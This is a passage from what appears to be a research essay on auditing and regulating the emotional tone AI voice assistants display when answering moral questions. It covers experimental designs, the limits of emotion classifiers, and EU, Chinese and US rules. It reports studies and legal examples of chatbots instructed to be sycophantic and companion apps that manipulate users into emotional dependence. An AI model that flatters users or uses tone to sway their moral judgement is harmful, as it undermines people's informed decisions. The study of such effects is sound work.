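An auditor could start with matched pairs of everyday moral questions, choosing pairs where the assistant will probably say yes to one question and no to the other. For example, "Is it all right to sell a bicycle my friend gave me?" and "Is it all right to sell a bicycle my friend lent me?" differ by one word. The auditor would play each question several times in the same calm recorded voice, because some assistants adapt their delivery to the user's. Repeating some questions in a worried or cheerful voice would show how much that adaptation matters.

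The auditor has to keep the audio, or the video if the assistant has a face, because a sentiment classifier run on a transcript scores only the wording. The wording can still reveal something about tone. *Bias Beneath the Tone* (2025) applied such a classifier to the text of AI-written replies for voice assistants and found consistent leanings in tone even when nobody had asked for a tone.

Estimating the share of warm replies to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 independent replies, by the standard formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026). But replies to the same question aren't independent. If an auditor collects ten replies to each question and those ten correlate at 0.5 (an assumed figure), the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, to about 2,100. Asking many questions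 a few times each is therefore more efficient than repeating a few questions many times.

The main comparison is between the emotion an assistant displays when it says yes and when it says no. Suppose it sounds warm in 70 per cent of its yeses and 65 per cent of its noes. Users can infer almost nothing about the answer from its warmth, and some may take a warm no less seriously than they should. If the figures were 80 and 10 per cent, the tone would mostly match the answer, and the auditor could listen to each of the few warm noes. Questions that the assistant sometimes answers yes and sometimes no are especially useful, because the auditor can compare its tone across different answers to the same question.

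### Human raters and speech-judging models

Displayed emotion is whatever listeners read from a voice, so human listeners have to set the standard. They could rate each clip from 1 to 7 for how much the speaker seems to approve of the act. Individual ratings vary a lot, but averages are steadier. If two listeners' ratings correlate at only 0.3, the averages of two panels of ten would correlate at about 0.81.

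Raters also hear the words, and "That is not permissible" may sound disapproving however the assistant says it. One remedy is to filter out the higher frequencies, which obscures the words but keeps much of the melody and rhythm. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that did this to test how well models could use prosody alone. Filtering also removes some of the voice quality that makes a speaker sound warm, so raters should hear the original clips as well.

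Because human ratings are slow and expensive, researchers have trained models to judge speech. *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that compares two spoken replies, picks the better one on each of several criteria and writes out its reasons. The paper's headline figure, 82.79 per cent agreement with human judges, is the average for four qualities of the content, such as honesty and helpfulness. Agreement on whether a reply had the requested emotion was 97.89 per cent.

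The emotion test was easier than an audit would be, because the wrong emotion in each pair was either neutral or from the opposite end of the range, such as sadness when the request was for happiness. An auditor needs to tell approval from politeness and concern from seriousness, and SageLM's emotional categories include none of these. Its agreement with people also fell when the two clips together lasted more than a minute, which could be a problem for long moral answers.

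Models seem to judge pairs of clips better than single ones. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* tested whether models could match replies to a user's tone. When the best model heard both versions of a remark, it matched them to the right replies 91.0 per cent of the time. When it heard only one version, it chose the right reply 65.3 per cent of the time (guessing would score 50 per cent). *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) compared a model's choices with human judges' choices on 416 pairs of clips and found close agreement. An auditor could therefore pair each reply with a neutral reading of the same words and ask a model which sounds more approving.

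An auditor could also label the words and the delivery separately. In *ParaS2S* (2025), one set of models describes a clip's speaking style in text, and a language model then scores the exchange using that description and the transcript. An auditor could show raters the style descriptions without the assistant's answers.

### Where the scoring tools fail

Current tools often miss emotion. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 280 clips of people acting seven emotions. The best system was right 44.3 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. Together the systems labelled 45 per cent of clips neutral, about three times the true share, and recognised only 15 per cent of the fearful ones. An auditor who relied on these systems would judge most assistants to be calmer than they sound.

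A tool that recognises emotion well in human speech may fail on an assistant's voice. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used classifier that scored 99.6 per cent on one set of human recordings. On synthetic versions of the same sentences it scored 15.3 per cent, even though annotators had removed the clips whose emotion was unclear. Training it on synthetic speech raised that score to 91.8 per cent but lowered its score on the human recordings to 15.0 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned features of particular kinds of audio more than features of emotion, so an auditor would need to check any tool against human ratings of the voice being tested.

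The most damaging error for this purpose is judging emotion by the words instead of the voice. Corrêa and colleagues gave four speech models 1,248 synthetic clips, many of which put sad words in a happy voice or the reverse, and told them to judge only the tone of voice. When the sentence named an emotion, the models labelled the voice correctly 25 to 29 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They gave the emotion in the words 80 to 100 per cent of the time. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) also found that models relied more on the text than on the sound.

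A judge that relies on the words and ignores the voice would probably label "permissible" as approving and "not permissible" as disapproving. The auditor would then conclude that the assistant's tone always matched its answers, and would miss the cheerful refusals that the audit was looking for. A simple precaution is to play the judge the same sentence spoken with several different emotions and check that its scores change.

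The accuracy of tools and the judgments of listeners also vary between cultures. In *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (Jeong, Na and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on English speech recognised 95.4 per cent of sad remarks by Korean students but only 19.3 per cent of angry ones. Both figures overstate its accuracy, because the software was given the emotion each student was supposed to be acting and checked only for that one. The clips in VocalAffectBench are all in General American English. An auditor would need raters from each country where an assistant is sold.

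Many programs that classify facial expressions use categories from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions that people everywhere recognise. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues replied in a 2019 review that people often scowl when they aren't angry and are often angry without scowling, so a face is weak evidence of what someone feels. This objection matters less for an animated assistant, because the audit concerns what viewers see in the face. But Barrett and colleagues also questioned how consistently people in different cultures read the same face, so a program's "happy" label can't replace asking viewers what they see.

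### Defining the effect on people

Let *A*(*w*, *e*) be the average moral acceptance among people who receive the words *w* with the displayed emotion *e*. The effect of the display is

effect(*w*, *e*) = *A*(*w*, *e*) − *A*(*w*, neutral).

In the example of the partner's messages, if the researcher assigned people to the voices at random and the average ratings were 4.3 for the warm voice and 4.0 for the neutral one, the effect of warmth would be +0.3 points.

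The "neutral" reading is a reference point and may still convey emotion. If it comes across as slightly sad, as the motionless chat balloon did, part of the apparent effect of warmth may come from that sadness. The researcher should therefore record several candidate readings and use the one that listeners rate closest to the middle of the scale.

### Crossing two answers with three displays

An experiment could test most of the claim about displayed emotion by presenting each of two answers in three voices and in writing.

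| Stated answer | Approving voice | Neutral voice | Disapproving voice | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is permissible" | Voice and words agree | Reference | Voice and words conflict | Words alone |
| "That is not permissible" | Voice and words conflict | Reference | Voice and words agree | Words alone |

Each participant would be in one of the eight groups, and all would rate the same acts. Comparing the transcript with the neutral voice would show whether hearing an answer has any effect beyond reading it.

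Using both answers matters because a disapproving voice could work in two different ways. It could lower acceptance whatever the answer, or it could add force to whichever answer it comes with, as anger seems to have done in the chat-balloon experiment. Let *P* be the effect of the disapproving voice on people told "permissible", and *N* its effect on people told "not permissible". Then

pull towards disapproval = (*P* + *N*) / 2

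added force = (*P* − *N*) / 2.

Suppose *P* is −0.2 and *N* is −0.4. The voice itself lowers acceptance by 0.3 points and also shifts it 0.1 points toward whichever answer is given. A researcher who tested only "That is permissible" would find the −0.2 but could not separate the two effects.

The wording also needs to be checked for emotion, and Jeong and colleagues' virtual-reality study offers a method. To find sentences whose emotion depended entirely on the voice, they had people judge the emotional content of candidate sentences and kept nine on which the judges did not agree, such as "It is supposed to rain heavily tomorrow." Thirty students then spoke these and three mildly emotional sentences in a happy, sad or angry voice to an animated character. One version of the character received the transcript with an emotion label, and the other only the transcript. Twenty-eight of the thirty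 students preferred the version with the label.

That study separated content from prosody in the users' speech but not in the character's. The character's voice stayed the same, but it added sympathetic phrases when it had the label. To study displayed emotion, a researcher would apply the method to the assistant's side by asking people to read possible answers and keeping those in which they didn't agree on an emotion. "That depends on what the two of you have agreed about privacy" might pass, but "That is not permissible" might not, because it seems disapproving even on paper. The possibility that wording alone conveys emotion is another reason to include a transcript group.

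Recorded answers keep the words fixed but are less natural than conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) instead used live spoken conversations with GPT-4o about feminism, in an experiment with 616 people. Participants' opinions shifted towards feminism even when the model had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI, which separated the effect of the conversation from that of thinking aloud. The researchers analysed persuasive techniques from transcripts, so the results don't show what the voice contributed.

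Their system used separate models to write and speak the replies, so a researcher could randomly vary the speaking model's tone without including the tone in the writing model's input. The wording of the replies would still come to differ between tones as people responded to what they heard, so a live experiment would measure the total effect of the displayed emotion, including the effect of the changes it causes in the conversation.

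### Manipulation checks, follow-up and debriefing

A **manipulation check** tests whether participants perceived what the researcher intended. Without one, a null result could mean either that the emotion didn't affect participants or that they never perceived it. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) makes the same point about models that ignore a user's tone. The study crosses frustrated wording with a frustrated voice and tests on the same clips whether the model perceived the frustration. An experiment on people should likewise check whether participants perceived the emotion in the material used to measure its effect.

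Checking that participants hear the intended emotion matters particularly for synthetic voices. Corrêa and colleagues asked 40 people to identify which of four emotions a clip expressed. The listeners were right for 70.8 per cent of human clips and for 39.4 to 62.0 per cent of synthetic ones, depending on the software. Suppose a voice shifts acceptance by a third of a standard deviation in people who hear the intended emotion and not at all in the rest. If 60 per cent hear it, the average effect falls to a *d* of 0.2, and detecting it takes almost three times as many participants as it would if everyone heard it.

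Testing the recordings on separate listeners beforehand is better than dropping participants who misheard them, as Zhang and colleagues did with the balloons. People who misread an angry voice may differ from people who misread a sad one, so dropping both can leave the groups no longer comparable. Any question about the voice should come after the moral rating, because it draws attention to the voice.

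**Preregistration** means filing the plan for an experiment before collecting the data. The plan for a study of displayed emotion should name the main comparison, the moral questions and the rules for excluding participants. An experiment with eight groups and a dozen questions allows hundreds of comparisons, and a few would look significant by chance.

A delayed follow-up shows whether the effect lasts. When Teng and colleagues retested participants after two weeks, the shift in participants' moral ratings had lasted, but the overall shift in how severely they wanted wrongdoers punished had disappeared. A follow-up should therefore cover more than one kind of outcome and include some new questions. Besides asking for opinions, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants the chance to commit money in line with their final view.

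Participants, including those who drop out, need an explanation afterwards, since the experiment may have changed their moral views without their noticing. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to confirm that people had understood. Frantzi and colleagues disclosed the instructions they had given the model. If there is a follow-up, an immediate debriefing could undo the effect the researcher wants to measure, but a late one leaves people with an altered view for two weeks. The delay is easier to justify for questions about birthday presents than for questions about, say, ending a relative's medical treatment.

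### How many participants it takes

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5 requires 63 people per group, and detecting one of *d* = 0.2 requires 392.

The chat-balloon experiment had about 47 people per group. If we ignore the statistical power gained by giving each person several dilemmas, groups of that size have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is at least 0.58. If the true *d* were 0.2, the experiment would detect it about 16 per cent of the time, and the observed effect would have to be at least 0.40, twice the true one, to reach significance. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat published effects as upper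 limits and to plan studies to detect the smallest difference that would matter.

The eight-group design needs 3,136 people at 392 per group. However, 196 per group are enough to detect an overall pull of 0.2 towards disapproval from the voice, because that estimate combines both answers. If each person rates four dilemmas and those ratings correlate at 0.2, averaging them reduces the requirement by a further 60 per cent, to about 80 per group.

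Letting every participant hear all the voices would reduce the required sample size further. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* works through an example in which 351 people are enough to detect a standardised difference of 0.15 within the same person. But participants would notice the changes of voice, so separate groups are worth the larger sample here.

### Combining how often with how much

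The two measurements come together in a simple calculation. Take a hypothetical assistant that sounds warm in 60 per cent of its moral answers, concerned in 20 per cent and neutral in 20 per cent. Suppose experiments have found that warmth raises acceptance by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and concern lowers it by 0.4. The net shift across all answers is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0 = +0.10.

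The average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.26.

The net figure describes the effect on users as a whole, and the absolute figure is closer to what happens in a single conversation. If the same assistant sounded warm 40 per cent of the time and concerned 30 per cent, the net shift would be zero, but the average absolute shift would be 0.24. Even the absolute figure is probably too low, because the effect of each display is an average across people. A warm voice that reassures some people and irritates others might have an average effect of +0.3 while shifting many individuals by more than that in either direction.

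Scoring errors affect the result. If a tool recognises only half of the warm and concerned replies and labels the rest neutral, the auditor will record 30 per cent warm instead of 60, and 10 per cent concerned instead of 20. Both measured shifts will be half their true size.

Neither figure shows whether the shifts are bad, because concern is appropriate for some acts and not others. The auditor should repeat the calculation separately for acts that most people consider wrong and acts that most people consider fine. The clearest cause for worry is warmth that raises acceptance of acts most people consider wrong.

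### What should count as a failure

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a display of emotion is harmless. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a real effect can produce such a result if there are too few participants or their responses vary too much. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter, for which there is no accepted threshold, and then testing whether the data rule out an effect that large or larger.

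Suppose an auditor sets the limit at a *d* of 0.2 in either direction and compares two groups of 392 people. The test uses a 90 per cent confidence interval, which extends about 0.12 on each side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.05 would pass, because the whole interval lies within the limit. An estimate of 0.35 would fail, because the whole interval lies above it. An estimate of 0.15 would be statistically significant, but the audit would be inconclusive, because the true effect could be on either side of the limit. A stricter limit requires more people. If the true effect is zero, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 430 people per group at a limit of 0.2 and about 1,700 at 0.1.

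*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used 0.1 because comparable earlier evidence was lacking. If users are evenly split over an act and their views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move about 4 in every 100 people from one side to the other. A counselling service with a few hundred clients might accept a shift of that size, but the developer of an assistant with millions of users has less reason to.

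The limit should apply to each display separately. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the hypothetical assistant's net shift of 0.10 is a *d* of 0.07, which is within either limit. The warm voice alone has a *d* of 0.2, twice the stricter limit.

A standardised effect is also hard for most people to picture, so the auditor could compare the tone's effect with the answer's. Suppose that, in a neutral voice, people told "permissible" rate an act 1.2 points more acceptable than people told "not permissible". If an approving voice raises acceptance by 0.3 points among those told "not permissible", the tone has cancelled a quarter of the answer's effect. A developer could reasonably treat that as a failure whatever the value of *d*, because the voice weakens the effect of the advice.

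### Who could run the tests

Developers are in the best position to measure what their assistants display, because they know which moral questions people ask and can test a voice before releasing it. They also profit from voices that people enjoy, which is a reason for someone else to check the results. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies show that a developer can recruit enough people for the experimental half and publish its methods and materials.

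University researchers could run the experiment on people without an AI company's help. At ten minutes each, 3,136 participants would need about 520 hours in total, which a modest research grant could fund. Outsiders would have more trouble measuring how assistants answer actual users. They can send an assistant their own questions, but they can't see how often users ask similar ones, and the voice in the app may differ from the one available to outside developers. A company could largely solve this by releasing a sample of recorded answers to a standard set of questions, along with the share of conversations that involve moral advice.

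A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could both make the recordings and run the experiment on people, if companies gave it access to voices before release. An app developer who picks a custom voice may have to test it alone, since nobody else will have heard it. Testers would need to repeat the recordings whenever the voice or the model behind it changed, but they could wait to repeat the experiment until the new recordings sounded different to listeners.

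## Rules and design choices that limit displayed emotion

Existing laws restrict an assistant's displayed emotion mainly when it leads to serious harm or makes users dependent. The main rules in the European Union, China and the United States set no standard for how an assistant should sound when it answers a moral question. Developers can largely choose the tone, so any further limits have to come from their own rules and product design.

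### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban two days later. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding and each case needs its own assessment. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

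The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
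4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An assistant sold in Europe might ease a user's doubts about reading a partner's messages with a cheerful "That depends." Such an assistant clearly meets the first condition, because the ban covers both the company that supplies a system and a business that uses it.

It is less clear whether a warm voice is a forbidden technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are mostly images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, while anybody can hear a warm voice. But the Commission's description of these techniques also covers people who are unaware of how an influence affects their values and opinions, which might describe this user. "Purposefully manipulative techniques" fits better, because the Commission's examples include background audio that makes users anxious, and the ban can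 cover people who notice an attempt to influence them but can't resist it.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them more highly. The law is therefore broader than philosophical accounts of manipulation that require intent. A model's habitual warmth, learned from listeners' preferences, could count as manipulation. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider can stay outside the ban by taking suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Testing the voice on listeners before release would presumably be one such precaution.

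The condition about behaviour is a bigger obstacle. The Commission accepts that manipulation can impair how people form opinions, but the ban still requires an effect on a decision, so making a user more tolerant of snooping is not enough. The impairment must also be substantial. If users were evenly split over reading the messages and the warm voice raised moral acceptance by 0.2 standard deviations, about 8 in 100 would switch from rejecting the practice to accepting it, and fewer would act on their new view. Authorities normally consider the average person in the affected group, who would probably decide the same way with either voice. However, they don't have to prove that a particular percentage of people changed their minds, because the consumer-law test that the Commission borrows is not statistical.

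Harm is the hardest condition to meet. The main types the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Loss of privacy is not on that list, although the partner might suffer psychological harm. The number of people affected helps determine whether a harm is significant, but the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. Slight shifts in moral acceptance would therefore not be a breach, even if they occurred in millions of people.

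The assistant in the example is probably legal under this article. The flat voice that reports a dangerous medicine recall could cause grave harm, but a regulator would struggle to show that flatness is a manipulative technique.

Two of the Commission's examples, both companion systems that display emotion to attract users, show that the ban depends heavily on harm. The first is an app that imitates human emotions and makes its users dependent, possibly to the point of suicidal behaviour, which the Commission uses to illustrate the kind of psychological harm the ban is meant to prevent. The second uses affective computing to be more appealing and engaging but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so it falls outside the ban.

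Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. The Commission comes closest to describing displayed emotion in its example here of a system that simulates emotional responses to children in a way that encourages unhealthy attachment and confuses them about real relationships. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this provision because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

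EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, even if it causes no significant harm. The Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. The resale company that uses a delighted voice to hide its commission might therefore face more legal risk under this directive than under the AI Act. The directive wouldn't help with the partner's messages, because reading them is not a purchase.

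### Reading emotion and showing it

The AI Act has specific rules for systems that recognise people's emotions and no equally specific rules for systems that display them.

| | Recognising a user's emotion | Displaying emotion to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | At work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Only the general bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation |
| Notice | The deployer must tell people that the system is operating | The provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
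| High-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight | Apply from 2 December 2027 | None for the display itself |

The duties to notify people come from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Covington lists chatbots, virtual assistants and AI companions among the systems that providers must identify as AI. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, points out that notifying people of emotion recognition doesn't make it lawful where the Act bans it.

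An amending law published in July postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems in fields such as biometrics, the group that includes emotion recognition. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio. For systems already on the market before August, this requirement began on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The mark identifies a voice as artificial but does not show whether its tone suits the answer.

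The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a voice. An assistant that detects fear in a user's voice and softens its reply may therefore come under the Act's emotion recognition rules, and an employer might not be allowed to use it with staff. An assistant that sounds equally cheerful to everyone does not infer emotions, so those rules do not cover it, even if its cheerfulness has more influence on what users find acceptable.

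### China's rules on emotional interaction

China regulates displayed emotion more directly. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists exclusions, including customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. The measures probably apply to a companion app that answers a single question about a partner's messages, but not to a general assistant that does the same.

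Two prohibitions in Article 8 could apply to tone. Providers may not pander to users to the point of inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. They also may not use manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Latham & Watkins call this manipulation "emotional manipulation", while the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) has "psychological manipulation". "Psychological" is broader and would more easily cover a voice that misleads users about how serious a matter is without changing their mood.

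The manipulation clause in Article 8 of the Chinese rules does not require significant harm, but it protects only the user, so it does not cover the partner whose messages get read. The EU's ban protects third parties but applies only to serious harm. Chinese fines are also far smaller, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service.

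Providers of these services must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The required topics include training data, emergencies, time spent on the service, and protection for children and older people, but not tone of voice, so a provider could complete the assessment without checking how its product sounds. Separate Chinese rules require expert ethical review of some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and this might lead to closer examination of a persuasive voice.

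Rules for animated characters may follow. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes draft measures on digital virtual humans that would fill a gap between rules for conversation and standards for physical robots.

### US state laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, mainly requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A New York law from November 2025 imposes similar duties.

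One exemption in the California law covers stand-alone smart speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations and don't produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker with a very tender voice might lose that exemption. Its operator would then have to provide notices and a crisis procedure but could keep the voice.

### Standards and developers' own rules

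IEEE 7014-2024, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals with how organisations should ethically design and use systems with "emulated empathy". It includes systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states, so it covers faces and voices as well as written replies. A company could follow a process like this and still not know whether its default voice makes users more accepting of snooping.

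The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation. Those rules are general enough to apply to tone of voice. The guidance for spoken conversation covered matters such as brevity, accents and interruptions, but included no test for whether an approving or worried tone suited the answer.

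The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes closer to such a test. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, which include appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. By that standard, an assistant may sound worried about a real danger but should not sound cheerful about a doubtful act. The constitution also lets Claude express any emotions it may have, while moderating them as a good professional would. But Anthropic uses the document to train a language model, so it may not affect the tone of voice if a separate component turns the reply into speech.

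### A restrained default on moral questions

A developer could have the assistant use an even, attentive tone whenever someone asks whether an act is acceptable. In a cascaded system, this takes a classifier that detects moral questions and a short style instruction for the speaking model. The supporting evidence is indirect. In the chat-balloon experiment, people changed their original view less when the balloon was plain than when it was angry, but nobody appears to have tested a restrained voice on moral questions.

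The main cost falls on ordinary conversations. Suppose that 2 per cent of questions are moral, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. The share of flagged questions that are really moral is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

Nearly three-quarters of the restrained replies would go to people asking about recipes or train times. A stricter classifier would make this less common but would miss more moral questions.

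Restraint can also send a signal. If an assistant has chatted brightly about holiday plans and turns sober when the user mentions a partner's phone, the user may take the change as disapproval. Restraint that begins only when the moral question comes up is probably the worst kind. A developer could reduce the contrast by keeping the assistant's usual tone moderate, or by letting it grow calmer over several replies.

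### A tone that follows the answer

Another option is to derive the displayed emotion from the assistant's assessment. The language model would output a rating of how serious its reservations were with each reply, and the speaking component would set its tone from that rating alone. PRISM's language model already outputs a target emotion with each reply, so this is feasible. The speaking component would have to stop adjusting the delivery to the user, or at least stop softening it when the reservations are serious.

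This would prevent cheerful warnings, but it would slow the assistant down and can't cover everything it says. A full-duplex assistant such as GPT-Live makes encouraging sounds before it has reached an answer, so there is no assessment for those sounds to reflect. The developer would need a separate rule for them, such as allowing "mhmm" and avoiding "yeah" while a user is explaining a plan.

Critics could object that a matching tone makes the assistant more persuasive, as anger seems to have done in the chat-balloon experiment. Whether the extra force is welcome depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose a matching tone adds 0.3 points of influence in the direction of the answer, and the assistant's answer is sound with probability *p*. The average gain in the right direction is

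0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3(2*p* − 1).

This comes to 0.24 points at *p* = 0.9 but only 0.06 at *p* = 0.6. A tone unrelated to the answer would add nothing on average, though it would mislead some individuals. Questions that divide thoughtful people may have no single right answer for the extra persuasive force to favour.

A developer could answer much of this objection by having the assistant match its tone to the stakes and express its verdict only in words. The assistant could sound equally serious whether it says that reading the messages is acceptable or unacceptable, because another person's privacy is involved either way. It would still sound light about choosing a film. Users could then infer from the tone that the question deserves thought, but they would have to listen to the reasons to learn which way the assistant leaned.

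### User controls and records of delivery

A control for adjusting an assistant's warmth would be easy to add, and many users would like it, but people tend to choose what they enjoy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that users generally prefer a flattering AI to one that pushes back. A warmth control could therefore increase the influence it was meant to limit, particularly if it also makes the wording more agreeable. A separate setting for advice, with a lower maximum, would let people keep a friendly voice for everything else. Few users would probably find this setting, though, so the default would still determine what most people hear.

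Logging lets someone check displayed emotion later, though it doesn't limit it. An assistant's provider could store the style instruction, the version of the voice, and measurements of pitch, loudness and speed next to each line of the transcript. These records would capture a sympathetic murmur that the transcript leaves out. They would also help the provider show a regulator what precautions it took.

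Such a log can be small. Ten minutes of compressed speech at 24 kilobits per second takes up 1.8 megabytes. Ten measurements a second, at two bytes each, take up only 12 kilobytes over the same period, and they needn't include any of the user's voice. But the measurements can't fully replace the audio, because they don't show which emotion a listener would have heard. Automatic emotion labels would introduce the errors of current classifiers. A provider could keep the audio of a small sample, with users' permission, and ask people to rate it. Without those ratings, the provider could keep a log for years and not notice that its assistant sounds pleased regardless of the subject.

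### Telling users about the influence

Lawmakers have taken up disclosure more readily than any other option, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested a version of it on flattery. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their life with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers always instructed the chatbot to be **sycophantic**, treating the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

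A quarter of the participants saw no label, and the rest saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The next added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most severe also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger ones slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their inclination to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for with the banners as without them, and the researchers suggest the flattery may work through those feelings.

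The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest improvement worth caring about. For the most severe warning label, they could rule out an improvement that large in people's willingness to make amends. They couldn't rule it out for people's belief that they were right, because the confidence intervals for both stronger labels extend to improvements of about 0.2. The most severe label reduced that belief by 0.09 and perceived objectivity by 0.11, but only the reduction in perceived objectivity was statistically significant.

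It is uncertain whether a warning about tone would do any better, because the experiment used text and its labels were about what the chatbot said. Van Zant and Berger's listeners remained open to a persuasive voice even after learning that the speaker had been paid, which is one reason for pessimism. If tone works by making people feel cared for, a label may again leave that feeling intact.

In Schwarz and Clore's telephone survey, the weather stopped affecting how people judged their lives once the interviewer had mentioned it. A label stating that a style setting produced the assistant's cheerful tone might work the same way, by giving users another explanation for feeling reassured. A sycophancy warning doesn't provide that explanation, because users learn only that the chatbot *may* be flattering them, not whether a particular reply is flattery. Researchers could test this by adding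 a tone label for some groups in an experiment that already varies the voice.

Someone talking to an assistant while cooking also won't see a banner. A spoken notice before every moral answer would soon become tiresome, and one at the start of the first conversation would be easy to forget. The notices that the EU and California require resemble the mildest banner, so on this evidence they probably do little to protect people's judgement. A company might still cite its notice as a reason not to change the assistant's voice.

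Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the model's behaviour, for instance by having it ask questions that help users think a situation through. This might also weaken the effect of tone. If the assistant asks, "What would your partner say if you told them you wanted to look?", it hasn't given a verdict that a warm tone could make more persuasive. The question could still sound like an accusation if the assistant asked it coldly.

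### Comfort, accessibility and crises

Limiting displayed emotion could make an assistant worse for people who depend on its voice. A blind user can't look at a screen for emphasis or a friendly icon, and almost everyone finds a monotone tiring and hard to follow. But much of what makes speech clear, such as stressing the important word and pausing between points, expresses no approval or disapproval. Developers can keep those features and limit only the ones that listeners hear as judgement.

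Stating a concern in words helps more people than conveying it only through tone of voice. A deaf user who reads captions and someone who finds tone hard to interpret can both understand "I'd be worried about your partner's trust."

Warmth is most justified when a user is in distress. China's measures require providers to respond to extreme emotion with content that calms users and encourages them to seek help, and a flat tone would suit that task badly. An assistant that is restrained by default should therefore show more warmth when someone seems to be in danger, even if they phrase their distress as a moral question, such as whether it would be wrong to leave their family behind.

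Less urgent cases are harder. A woman who is crying asks whether it would be wrong to leave her husband. She deserves sympathy, but if the assistant answers her question in a tender voice, she may take the tone as encouragement to leave or to stay. The assistant could say warmly that it is sorry she is going through this, then discuss the decision in a calmer tone. The sympathy would then clearly be for her, not for either choice. It is still unknown whether listeners make that distinction, but researchers could test this with the same recorded answers.
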